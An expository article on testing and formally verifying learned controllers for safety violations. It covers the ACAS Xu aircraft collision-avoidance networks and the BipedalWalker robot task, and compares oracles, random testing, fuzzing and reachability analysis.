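# Testing deep reinforcement-learning controllers for safety violations on four benchmark tasks

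## What testing a learned controller involves

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something, such as a car or a walking robot, by letting it act in a simulation and rewarding it for good outcomes. Engineers call the trained network a controller, or policy. Nobody writes its rules down, so software testers can't look for mistakes by reading them. They instead run the controller from many starting conditions and look for the ones that lead to a crash, collision or fall. Since 2022, much of this work has used the same four simulated tasks.

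In the ACAS Xu task, 45 neural networks generate turn advisories for an aircraft that has to avoid another aircraft. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross generated ground with steps, pits and stumps without falling. In the driving task, a car drives through traffic in CARLA, an open-source city simulator, and must not hit other vehicles or buildings. In cooperative navigation, or Coop Navi, three agents have to cover a set of landmarks together without colliding with each other.

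"Deep reinforcement learning" is a slightly loose label for the controllers in these tasks. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) applied a testing tool of the same name to controllers for all four tasks. The aircraft networks in that study learned from labelled examples of the best action (supervised learning), and one of the two driving controllers learned by copying expert demonstrations (imitation learning). The other driving controller, the walker and the navigating agents learned by reinforcement. The same tests work on all of them because the tester needs no access to the network's internals and observes only how the episode unfolds.

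### The controller and its environment

In the CARLA driving task, the controller receives a picture of the scene ten times a second and returns a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator moves every vehicle accordingly, then returns a new scene and a number called the reward. The reward is positive for following the route towards the destination, and collisions, running red lights and speeding reduce it. This loop repeats until the car arrives, fails or runs out of time. One such run is called an episode, which *DreamTest* (2026) defines in almost the same terms.

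The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (the situations the car can be in), a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

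"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Once the starting state is fixed, everything that follows comes from the controller's choices and any randomness the simulator adds. Testers usually treat the controller's observations as the state. This is a simplification for a car that drives by camera, because a single image shows where the other vehicles are but not how fast they are moving.

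### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test case is a starting condition for the environment. The tester lets the controller act from there and gives the resulting episode to an oracle, the rule that decides between pass and fail. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) write the test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes all the random numbers the simulator will draw. The oracle O(x, π) is 0 if the controller π passes and 1 if it fails. With the key fixed, the same test on the same deterministic controller always gives the same episode, so anyone can replay a crash. However, in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) knew of no way to fully control the randomness in the CARLA simulator, since it picks at random which way vehicles turn at intersections.

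Testers of image classifiers often use a consistency oracle. They alter an image in a way that should not matter and flag the network if its output changes. This rule flags far too much when applied to a controller, because a controller can make many wrong decisions without causing a safety violation. Pang and colleagues showed this with a driving controller that had won a track of the CARLA competition. They ran it 1,000 times for ten seconds (100 frames) each, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing one frame per run never caused a collision. Collisions occurred in 1.5% of runs with 5% of frames forced, in 6.0% with 25% forced, and in only 11.5% with half forced.

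The forced frames were chosen at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about a wrong turn at the most dangerous moment. It does show that a single odd decision is a poor sign of danger, because the controller can steer again a tenth of a second later. A collision is clearly a safety violation, so crashes became the standard oracle on these tasks.

A crash oracle passes any controller that performs badly without crashing. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that wastes energy. Such faults have no clear oracle, because nobody knows the best reward a controller could have earned from a given start. The paper's method trains a second controller on the records of the first and flags every start from which the second earns more. *Gimitest* (2026) instead defines a bug as a failure on an easier version of a case that the controller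 has already solved. On a task where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the pole starts closer to upright in the easier version, and the method found more than 100 such bugs.

Even the definition of a crash varies between studies. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues counted only collisions. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also counted any car that had not reached its destination within 200 steps, so one that waits forever at a junction fails only under their definition.

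### Fair starting conditions

Testers on these tasks change only the starting condition and leave the episode alone once the controller has taken its first action. If they interfered midway, for instance by placing a van in the car's lane at second five, the resulting crash might not correspond to anything that could happen on a real road. Pang and colleagues accept that they may miss faults by changing only the start. They left changing several intermediate states for later work because keeping the whole sequence realistic looked too hard.

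Even an untouched episode can be an unfair test. If the car starts two metres from a wall and is heading towards it at motorway speed, it will crash whatever the controller does, and retraining cannot prevent that. Betten and colleagues call a test case solvable if some sequence of actions from its starting state would pass the oracle. They point out that an unsolvable case gives no information about the controller's quality. Including unsolvable cases in the failure count makes the controller look worse than it is.

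Sometimes the set-up of a test guarantees that a case is solvable. In the CARLA tests of Pang and colleagues, the controlled car starts at a standstill and the other vehicles do not cause crashes, so staying put is always safe. That argument works only because their oracle checks for collisions. If the car must also arrive on time, staying put is a failure, and the tester needs other evidence that the route can be driven.

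The other evidence that a case is solvable usually comes from a second controller. Betten and colleagues keep a test case only if at least one controller in a set passes it. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if an independently trained reference controller completes the task from the same start. Their reference controller for walking failed on none of the random starts they tried, and the one for driving failed on 2.5%. A pass proves that a case is solvable, but a better controller might also solve a case that every available controller fails. This check therefore excludes some real faults, which will tend to occur in the hardest situations.

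### How far random testing goes

The simplest way to choose test cases is to draw each one independently at random. The failure rate p is the chance that the controller crashes on a randomly drawn test case. The chance that the first crash comes on test k is (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, and the first crash takes 1/p tests on average. The chance that n tests find no crash is (1 − p)^n.

Kang and colleagues estimated a 1.6% failure rate for their walking controller from 1,000 random starts. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a cart-and-pole controller that failed much less often, on 226 of 100,000 random tests (0.226%).

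| Controller | Failure rate p | Average tests to first crash, 1/p | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one crash | Chance that 1,000 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (Kang and colleagues) | 1.6% | about 63 | 186 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Cart and pole (Lin and colleagues) | 0.226% | about 442 | about 1,324 | about 10% |

The averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because a tester who stops after 1/p tests still has about a 37% chance of having seen no crash. The standard deviation of the number of tests needed is about as large as the mean, so the average of 491.5 tests that Lin and colleagues measured over 20 repetitions is consistent with the 442 given by the formula.

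How long 442 tests take depends on the simulator. In 12 hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues ran about 445,000 walking episodes, and 1.81% of them ended in a crash, close to the estimate from 1,000 starts. In the same amount of time, they ran only 2,377 driving episodes. At those speeds, 442 tests take less than a minute for the walker and more than two hours for the car.

Random testing is also informative when it finds no failures. If n independent tests all pass, a failure rate above roughly 3/n would have produced at least one crash with 95% probability. A thousand passing tests therefore make it likely that the rate is below 0.3%, but they cannot show that it is zero. The rate also applies only to the distribution of starting conditions that the tester sampled, so a rate of 1.6% on generated terrain does not predict how often a robot would fall on a real hillside.

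### Fuzzing and formal verification

Fuzzing, a technique borrowed from ordinary software testing, is designed to make use of near misses, which random testing does not use. The fuzzer begins with a pool of random starting conditions, called seeds. It picks a seed, makes a small change to it (a mutation), and runs the controller from the new start. If the run ends in a crash, the fuzzer records the test case. If there is no crash but the run looks promising, for example because the car earned less reward than it did from the original seed, the fuzzer adds the new start to the pool, where it can be mutated in turn. This continues until the budget, a set number of hours or tests, runs out.

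Fuzzing assumes that starting states that lead to crashes lie near one another, and that something measurable, usually the reward, indicates where they are. When both assumptions hold, a fuzzer finds more crashes than random testing with the same budget; otherwise, it spends its time in the wrong places. Either way, each crash from a solvable start proves that the controller has a fault. Fuzzing can't provide a failure rate, because its tests are chosen to find crashes, so the share that crash depends on the search as well as the controller. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is also harder to interpret than a random one of the same size, because the simple formula for missed failures no longer applies.

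Neither method can show that a controller never crashes. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry widely uses sampling-based testing because it scales, but that it gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee by checking whether every starting state in a set I, usually infinite, avoids the unsafe states at every step up to a time limit.

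The main technique is reachability analysis. Starting from the set I, the verifier computes a region that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and it repeats this until the time limit. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, no start in I can lead to a crash within that time. This single computation covers more cases than any number of tests could.

The regions have to be overestimates, though, and the excess can build up from step to step. When a region touches an unsafe state, the cause may be a real crash or just this excess, so a failed proof is not a counterexample. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early attempts to analyse the network and its environment together often suffered badly from this problem. The computation also grows steeply with the number of state dimensions. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande,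 Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report improvements but still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications. Verification also requires equations for how the environment changes, while testing needs only a simulator.

Verifying the network on its own is much easier. For example, one can prove that it never recommends a left turn for a certain range of inputs, and tools for proving such open-loop properties scale to large networks. But these proofs cover single recommendations, while whether two aircraft collide depends on dozens of recommendations in a row and on how the aircraft respond. Most verification work on the ACAS Xu networks had been open-loop when Bak and Tran (2022) analysed an approximation of the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is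 Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. They found the system unsafe even under these favourable conditions, which makes the failure hard to dismiss, although a proof of safety under the same conditions would have been weak evidence of safety in real flight.

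## ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance, from 2016

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, also instructs pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can instruct them to turn as well. The 45 networks in this task are a compressed form of the rules for turning.

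### From a table to 45 networks

Those rules come from a calculation. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process that penalises near collisions and, to a lesser degree, unnecessary alerts. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones, to score every advisory a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

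The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the next advisories a′. An advisory's score therefore includes its later consequences, assuming the system issues the best advisory at every later step. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

Seven quantities make up the state:

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 ft, or 18.5 km |
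| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, τ | nine values from 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | the five advisories |

The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second).

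The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, which still had 120 million grid points with five scores each and needed over 2 GB. They wanted less than 120 MB so the system could run on older computers that regulators had already certified for aircraft. In 2016, Julian and other co-authors had proposed storing a neural network instead of the table.

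Julian and colleagues trained the network by supervised learning, with the table's entries as labelled examples. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score and a small error can swap them. They increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or another advisory too high, which raised the figure to 90–94%. The final network occupied 2.4 MB and differed from the table at about 2% of grid points, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory.

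To make it faster, they split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and trained a small network on each part. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. Only one network runs at a time. For example, if the last advisory was weak right and the aircraft are at the same altitude (τ = 0), the system uses the network for those two values.

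In ten million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had 185 near collisions per million, against 147 for the table. Part of the problem was a penalty that made the table's scores jump sharply between neighbouring states, which a small network can't reproduce well. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. They also corrected the training for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final set had 145 near collisions per million, about 20 fewer than the table over ten million encounters, which is too small a difference to be confident that the networks were safer. They also reversed the direction of their advisories slightly more often than the table did.

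Researchers who test and verify these controllers use a closely related public set of networks, with 50 units in each of six layers rather than the 45 that Julian and colleagues describe. In the public set, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score. These networks are an early prototype, and no aircraft relies on them. Pang and colleagues mention NASA flight tests and planned installation on Navy aircraft when they introduce the task, but the ACAS Xu flight test took place in 2014, two years before anyone proposed the networks.

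### One encounter, second by second

Bak and Tran published complete records of four near collisions that they found with the public networks. They define a near collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. In one of the four, a drone flies at 114 ft/s (125 km/h) while an intruder approaches from behind and to its left at 1,100 ft/s. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, and the intruder flies straight throughout.

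- **0 seconds.** The intruder is 61,462 feet away. This is outside the system's range, so the advisory is clear of conflict.
- **1 to 6 seconds.** The intruder is in range. The network for "previous advisory: clear of conflict" keeps giving clear of conflict, and the drone flies straight.
- **7 seconds.** At 54,540 feet, the same network gives weak right. The drone begins to turn, and from the next second the system uses the network for "previous advisory: weak right".
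- **8 to 53 seconds.** That network gives weak right every second. The distance shrinks to 8,639 feet.
- **54 to 60 seconds.** The advisory changes to strong right for four seconds, to weak right for two and back to strong right, with a different network taking over after each change.
- **61 seconds.** The aircraft are 254 feet apart.

By then, the drone has turned 88.5° to the right. The system's advisories caused the near collision. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have crossed behind the drone and passed safely about 4,260 feet to its right if the drone had ignored the advisories and flown straight.

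Bak and Tran use this case to criticise a common way of judging such systems, which is to count near collisions in a large simulation with and without the system. A system that prevents a thousand near collisions and causes ten looks very good by this measure. Comparing the totals may be a reasonable way to decide whether to install the system, but it doesn't show that the system caused ten near collisions.

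### Proofs about single advisories

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that either proves that a network satisfies a property or finds an input that violates it. Each of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network computes max(0, x), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output x). Fixing every unit as on or off reduces the network to linear equations, which standard algorithms solve easily, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts without fixing any units and adjusts a candidate solution until each unit's output equals max(0, x). It treats a unit's on and off cases separately only when repeated adjustment fails.

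Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The longest group of proofs, for the first property, took over 100 hours of computing time.

| Property | Required advisory or score | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
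| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Holds for all |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | Holds for all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer |
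| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a turn that has already begun can continue even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because of a real error: the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. The proofs used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, with safeguards against accumulated rounding error but no guarantee against it.

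Property 3 concerns a single advisory, and the network can satisfy it in every case without preventing a collision. The property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are flying towards each other, each at 960 ft/s or more. They meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves the aircraft only a couple of dozen feet sideways in that time.

None of the ten properties applies during any of the drone encounter's 61 seconds, because each covers other speeds, angles, distances or values of τ. Proving all ten for every network named in them would not have ruled out this near collision.

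*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a random input makes the same networks violate property 2. Its bounds were closer together than those from an earlier method, ProbStar, in about the same time. A third method, BaB, timed out on every network. The paper describes property 2 differently from Katz and colleagues. It counts an output as unsafe when clear of conflict is the best advisory, even though that is normally the right advisory when the intruder is distant and slower. Its figures may not be comparable with the 2017 results, depending on which version the code uses.

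Other recent papers use HCAS and VCAS, which are separate networks for horizontal and vertical advisories. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes them as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. Results for HCAS and VCAS don't apply to the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

### Proofs about whole encounters

To check whole encounters, Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads there. They repeated this step, going back one second each time. If no earlier state remained, that group was unreachable. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet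 apart, they had found an encounter that begins outside the system's range and ends in a near collision.

The system has infinitely many states, so the researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. This makes the backward calculation exact for the rounded system and avoids the growing overestimates of forward reachability analysis. A near collision in the rounded system might not occur in the real one, so they replayed each candidate with the original networks and no rounding. They usually found and confirmed a near collision in less than a minute.

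These cases rule out a safety proof for the public networks over their full operating range, but proofs for parts of the range are still possible. Bak and Tran took 32 minutes to prove the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They also proved it safe, in about a minute, for fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the drone and 185 ft/s for the intruder. An earlier analysis of the simpler HCAS networks at the same speeds took 227 hours of processor time.

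The proofs cover only the rounded system, and they check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,000 ft/s, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. The time between checks doesn't affect the counterexamples, because in those the aircraft are inside the zone at the moment of a check.

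Bak and Tran also tried random testing, with 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 near collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. A tester would need about 264,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, about one encounter in 21 million was a near collision. Random testing also missed whole types of failure. In the same-altitude near collisions it found, the drone flew at 452 ft/s at most, whereas the backward search found one with the drone at 882 ft/s.

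### Causes of the near collisions

Compression error is one possible cause. Property 8 shows that the networks sometimes disagree with the table, and the first set of small networks had 25% more near collisions than the table in simulation. However, Bak and Tran did not run the table on their four encounters, so it is unknown whether the table would have handled them safely. The table also had 147 near collisions per million simulated encounters, although those simulations included sensor noise.

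In one of the four cases, a drone and a slow intruder fly towards a near collision for more than two and a half minutes. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180° to 180°. Both angles mean directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input the likely cause.

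The role of switching between networks is less clear, and no study has isolated it as a cause. Julian and colleagues trained each network separately, so neighbouring networks may disagree where one takes over from another. The preference for repeating an advisory comes instead from the table, whose designers wanted to avoid sudden reversals. This preference may explain why the drone in the worked example kept turning right for 54 seconds. In another case, with a fast drone, Bak and Tran note that the aircraft would probably have missed each other if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the last few seconds. They ended up 498.5 feet apart, just inside the limit.

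The papers also differ slightly on which network should run. Katz and colleagues list the nine values of τ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, while Bak and Tran have 50 in place of 40. Bak and Tran's record of the fast-drone encounter changes networks at 35 seconds, halfway between 20 and 50, so their simulation did use 50. If 40 is correct, the wrong network ran for part of that encounter. The same-altitude cases are unaffected because τ is always 0 there.

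In the remaining case, the system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that the advisory comes too late, and they propose a longer range so that the turn can start earlier. The choice of turn is at least as much to blame as its timing, because in their model a strong left turn for 30 seconds from the same moment, followed by straight flight, would have kept the drone about 5,500 feet from the intruder.

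### Stress testing ACAS Xa

Late advisories have clearer consequences in ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of this system done for the Federal Aviation Administration during its development. The tests used official prototypes that give climb and descend advisories, not the 45 networks. Unlike fuzzing, the method keeps the starting positions fixed and searches over what the pilots do during the encounter.

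The search uses reinforcement learning to choose pilot behaviour. Its reward combines a bonus for a near collision, a penalty for the distance by which the aircraft miss each other, and a term that favours behaviour more probable under a statistical model of air traffic built from radar data. Without the last term, the search would mostly find cases where pilots suddenly dive at each other, which no advisory system could prevent.

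Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. The searches started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and looked for the worst plausible behaviour, so these figures are not failure rates. Many of the cases involved the delay before a pilot reacts, which the researchers set at five seconds for a first advisory. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, and the pilot then climbed from below towards the other aircraft. The three-aircraft searches also exposed a design fault the developers already knew about. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up with the same instruction.

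They then searched from 2,700 starting positions for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, and found 28. In several, ACAS X gave its advisory later than TCAS, too late for aircraft that were climbing or turning quickly. The delay is partly deliberate, because waiting longer avoids many unnecessary alerts. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS Xa gave about half as many alerts as TCAS. A search for encounters in which only TCAS fails found 39. This fits with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS Xa had 17–54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

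### The task in fuzzing studies

Pang and colleagues applied fuzzing to the 45 networks. Each test case sets the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and a mutation changes them slightly. They cap all speeds at 1,100 ft/s, run each encounter for 100 steps, and count a collision as a failure. Each simulated second takes only about 6 milliseconds of computing, and a 12-hour campaign found over 100 crashes.

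Mazouni and colleagues reused this set-up in their replication, where the plain fuzzer found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz. They describe the starting condition as four numbers, but each network has five inputs, so a test can't vary all five independently, and it can't vary τ either. They also found that generating a random start takes longer than mutating an existing one, so random testing gets through fewer tests in a fixed number of hours.

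The limits exclude some known failures. In three of Bak and Tran's four near collisions, the intruder flies faster than 1,100 ft/s, though only 0.3 ft/s faster in the worked example. The fourth happens in an encounter that lasts 159 seconds. If a step is one second, as in their simulation, a 100-step test would reach that near collision only if it started partway through the encounter. Finding no more crashes on this task therefore would not show that the networks are safe throughout their operating range.

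Pang and colleagues write that every starting condition they use is solvable. They describe no check of this for ACAS Xu, where an aircraft can't stay put as the car can in the driving task.

Unsolvable starts certainly exist in this task. At speed v and turn rate ω, an aircraft that turns as hard as it can for t seconds moves sideways by

(v/ω) · (1 − cos ωt).

A drone flying at 100 ft/s with a strong turn of 3° per second needs about 14 seconds to move 500 feet to the side. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,100 ft/s from less than about 16,800 feet away arrives sooner than that, so no sequence of the five advisories can keep the two aircraft 500 feet apart. If both aircraft fly at 1,100 ft/s, this minimum starting distance is about 9,100 feet. The claim therefore depends on how far apart the aircraft start and on what distance counts as a collision, but Pang and colleagues don't report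 either distance.

Some indirect evidence supports them. When they later retrained the networks, they labelled the crash sequences by hand with actions that avoid the collision, so they must have found such actions in those cases. A tester could easily check directly whether each crash was avoidable by flying it again five times, holding a different one of the five advisories constant each time. Any run without a collision would prove that the start was solvable. In the worked example, this check would have succeeded at once, because the drone only had to fly straight on.

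## Bipedal walking over generated terrain, from 2016

The ACAS Xu networks learned to copy a table of good advisories. Nobody has such a table for walking, so a walking controller has to learn by trial and error. BipedalWalker is a common task for this kind of learning. Oleg Klimov created it for Gym, a collection of reinforcement-learning tasks that OpenAI released in 2016. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, still includes it.

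### The robot and its reward

The robot has a body (the hull) and two legs, each with a hip and a knee. It starts upright at the left end of a course and has to walk to the right end. At every step, the controller sets the speeds of the four joint motors, each between −1 and 1. It bases them on 24 numbers, which Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page lists:

| What the robot senses | Number of values |
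|---|---|
| Hull: angle, angular velocity, horizontal speed, vertical speed | 4 |
| Hips and knees: angle and speed of each joint | 8 |
| Legs: whether each one touches the ground | 2 |
| Laser rangefinder: distances to the ground | 10 |

The controller's inputs do not include the robot's position on the course. The controller also has no memory, so an obstacle the robot has already crossed can affect the controller's decisions only through the robot's posture and speed afterwards.

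The robot earns a little over 300 points for walking the whole course, and loses 100 for falling and a small amount for using its motors. The episode ends when the hull touches the ground or the robot passes the right end of the course. Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, OpenAI's page for an earlier version, defines solving the task as averaging 300 points over 100 consecutive attempts.

Under this reward, a controller gains little by eliminating its last few falls. A fall lowers the score by at most about 400 points, which is the penalty plus everything the robot would have earned by walking on. The walker fails in 1.6% of runs, so preventing all of its falls would raise the average score by at most about 6 points.

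### The hardcore terrain and the public controller

The task has a normal and a "hardcore" version. Pang and colleagues do not say which one they modified, but it must have been the hardcore version, because their robot meets steps, pits and stumps. According to *TRACED* (2025), a paper on generating training environments automatically, the normal version has only gentle slopes, while the hardcore version adds all three obstacles in random sizes.

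The walker tested was a publicly available one, already trained with Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), an algorithm that uses two kinds of network. The actor chooses the actions. The critics estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state, and the actor learns to prefer actions that the critics score highly. If a critic overrates a bad action, the actor learns to take it.

TQC reduces these overestimates by making each critic predict a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single average. In the example settings of SB3 Contrib, the code library that provides the algorithm, there are two critics with 25 values each. In each training update, TQC sorts the 50 values for the next state and throws away the four highest. The critics then learn from targets of the form r + γz, where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor and z one of the 46 remaining values.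 (A further term encourages the actor to keep trying varied actions.)

Kang and colleagues give the walker's size as 690,000 weights, but an actor with 24 inputs, layers of 400 and 300 units, and four outputs needs only about 130,000. The rest belong to the critics, which are used in training but not in testing.

Hugging Face, a website that hosts trained models, has two public TQC walkers. *TQC Agent playing BipedalWalker-v3* learned on the normal terrain, and *TQC Agent playing BipedalWalkerHardcore-v3* learned on the hardcore terrain. The testers probably used the second, because a robot that had only walked on gentle slopes would be unlikely to get through steps and pits with so few falls.

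If so, the walker is less reliable than a 1.6% failure rate suggests. The hardcore agent's listed average score is 208 points, with a spread of 121, and solving the task requires 300. If every run either finished with about 300 points or failed, an average of 208 would mean that at least 23% of runs failed, since a failed run rarely earns much less than −100.

Much of the gap comes from the length of the tests. A full hardcore episode can last 2,000 steps, whereas the tests stop after 300. But if the risk of falling were the same throughout, a 1.6% rate over 300 steps would grow to only about 10% over 2,000. The tests may also be easier for other reasons, such as the flat ground at the start of every course, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

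### A course and one mutation

A test case for the walker is a list of 15 ground types. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest description: each value is a whole number from 0 to 3, and the four numbers stand for flat ground, a pit, steps and a stump. One possible course is:

- flat, stump, **steps**, pit, flat, steps, stump, stump, pit, flat, steps, pit, stump, flat, steps

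A mutation might change only the third value:

- flat, stump, **pit**, pit, flat, steps, stump, stump, pit, flat, steps, pit, stump, flat, steps

The robot now has to cross two pits in a row after the first stump. The simulator also adds flat ground that is not in the list. Pang and colleagues keep the first 20 "frames" flat so that the robot cannot fail immediately. These frames are probably pieces of ground, not time steps, because Docs.rs' *gmgn 0.4.3*, a version of the environment in another programming language, starts each course with a pad of 20 ground tiles. A flat stretch also separates each obstacle from the next, so that a good walker can recover in between. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same layout in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*.

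Pang and colleagues mutate a course by adding small random whole numbers to its values, though Mazouni and Gotlieb found in the replication that about one mutation in five changed nothing in the original code. The values only label types of obstacle, so a smaller change in value doesn't mean a smaller change to the course, as it would for an aircraft's position in feet. Turning a stump into a pit is no smaller a change than turning it into steps. Two courses are similar only in that they share most of their obstacles.

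Kang and colleagues describe the 15 values as continuous, which does not fit this encoding. With four ground types, there are 4¹⁵ courses, or about 1.07 billion. In principle, one machine could run them all in a little over three years at the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests. If 1.8% of all courses led to a fall, as in those tests, there would be about 19 million failing courses.

Many of these would repeat the same fall. If the robot trips at the fourth obstacle, the ground far beyond it did not affect the fall. About 4.2 million courses share any given first four ground types, and with the obstacle sizes held fixed, nearly all of them would end the same way. A tool that finds thousands of failing courses may therefore have found only a few faults.

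The 300-step limit adds to this problem. If the 15 obstacles are spread over the whole course, a robot that needs 1,000 steps to finish would reach only the first four or five during a test. Mutating the later ones would then waste a test.

### When a fall counts

The oracle reports a failure if the robot falls within the 300 steps. Pang and colleagues define a fall as the robot's head touching the ground, and Mazouni and colleagues define it as the body touching the ground. The robot has only a hull and legs, so both definitions amount to the hull touching the ground, which already ends an episode in Gym.

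A robot passes if it stands still until time runs out, as with a driving oracle that checks only for collisions, so it could solve every course just by keeping its balance at the start. But Pang and colleagues intend the courses to be solvable in a stronger sense, and they put flat ground between the obstacles so that the robot can get past them.

Kang and colleagues' reference controller had no recorded falls, which gives some support to the stronger claim, but the rule for a fall doesn't measure how far the controller walked. To confirm the claim, a tester could also require the reference controller to get past the point where the tested one fell. This would be easy to check because the simulator already tracks the robot's position, even though the controller never receives it as input.

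### Forward and backward falls

Besides counting falls, Kang and colleagues tried to find out how the walker loses its balance. They recorded the robot's motion in each failing episode, reduced the records to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, and clustered them. For a small sample, they then estimated how much each input contributed to the controller's decision at every step and plotted the results as heatmaps.

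Kang and colleagues describe two clusters of falls. In one, the robot was moving slowly with unstable support from its legs and fell forward. In the other, it became unstable towards the rear, failed to get its legs back under itself, and fell backward. The heatmaps looked similar within each cluster but differed between the two, so the researchers conclude that the clusters have different root causes.

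This is based on four trajectories, two from each of two clusters. They show that the walker can fall in at least two ways, but not how common either one is. There were many more clusters, about 16 on average for the tool with the most varied falls. The remaining clusters could contain other kinds of fall or just small variations on these two.

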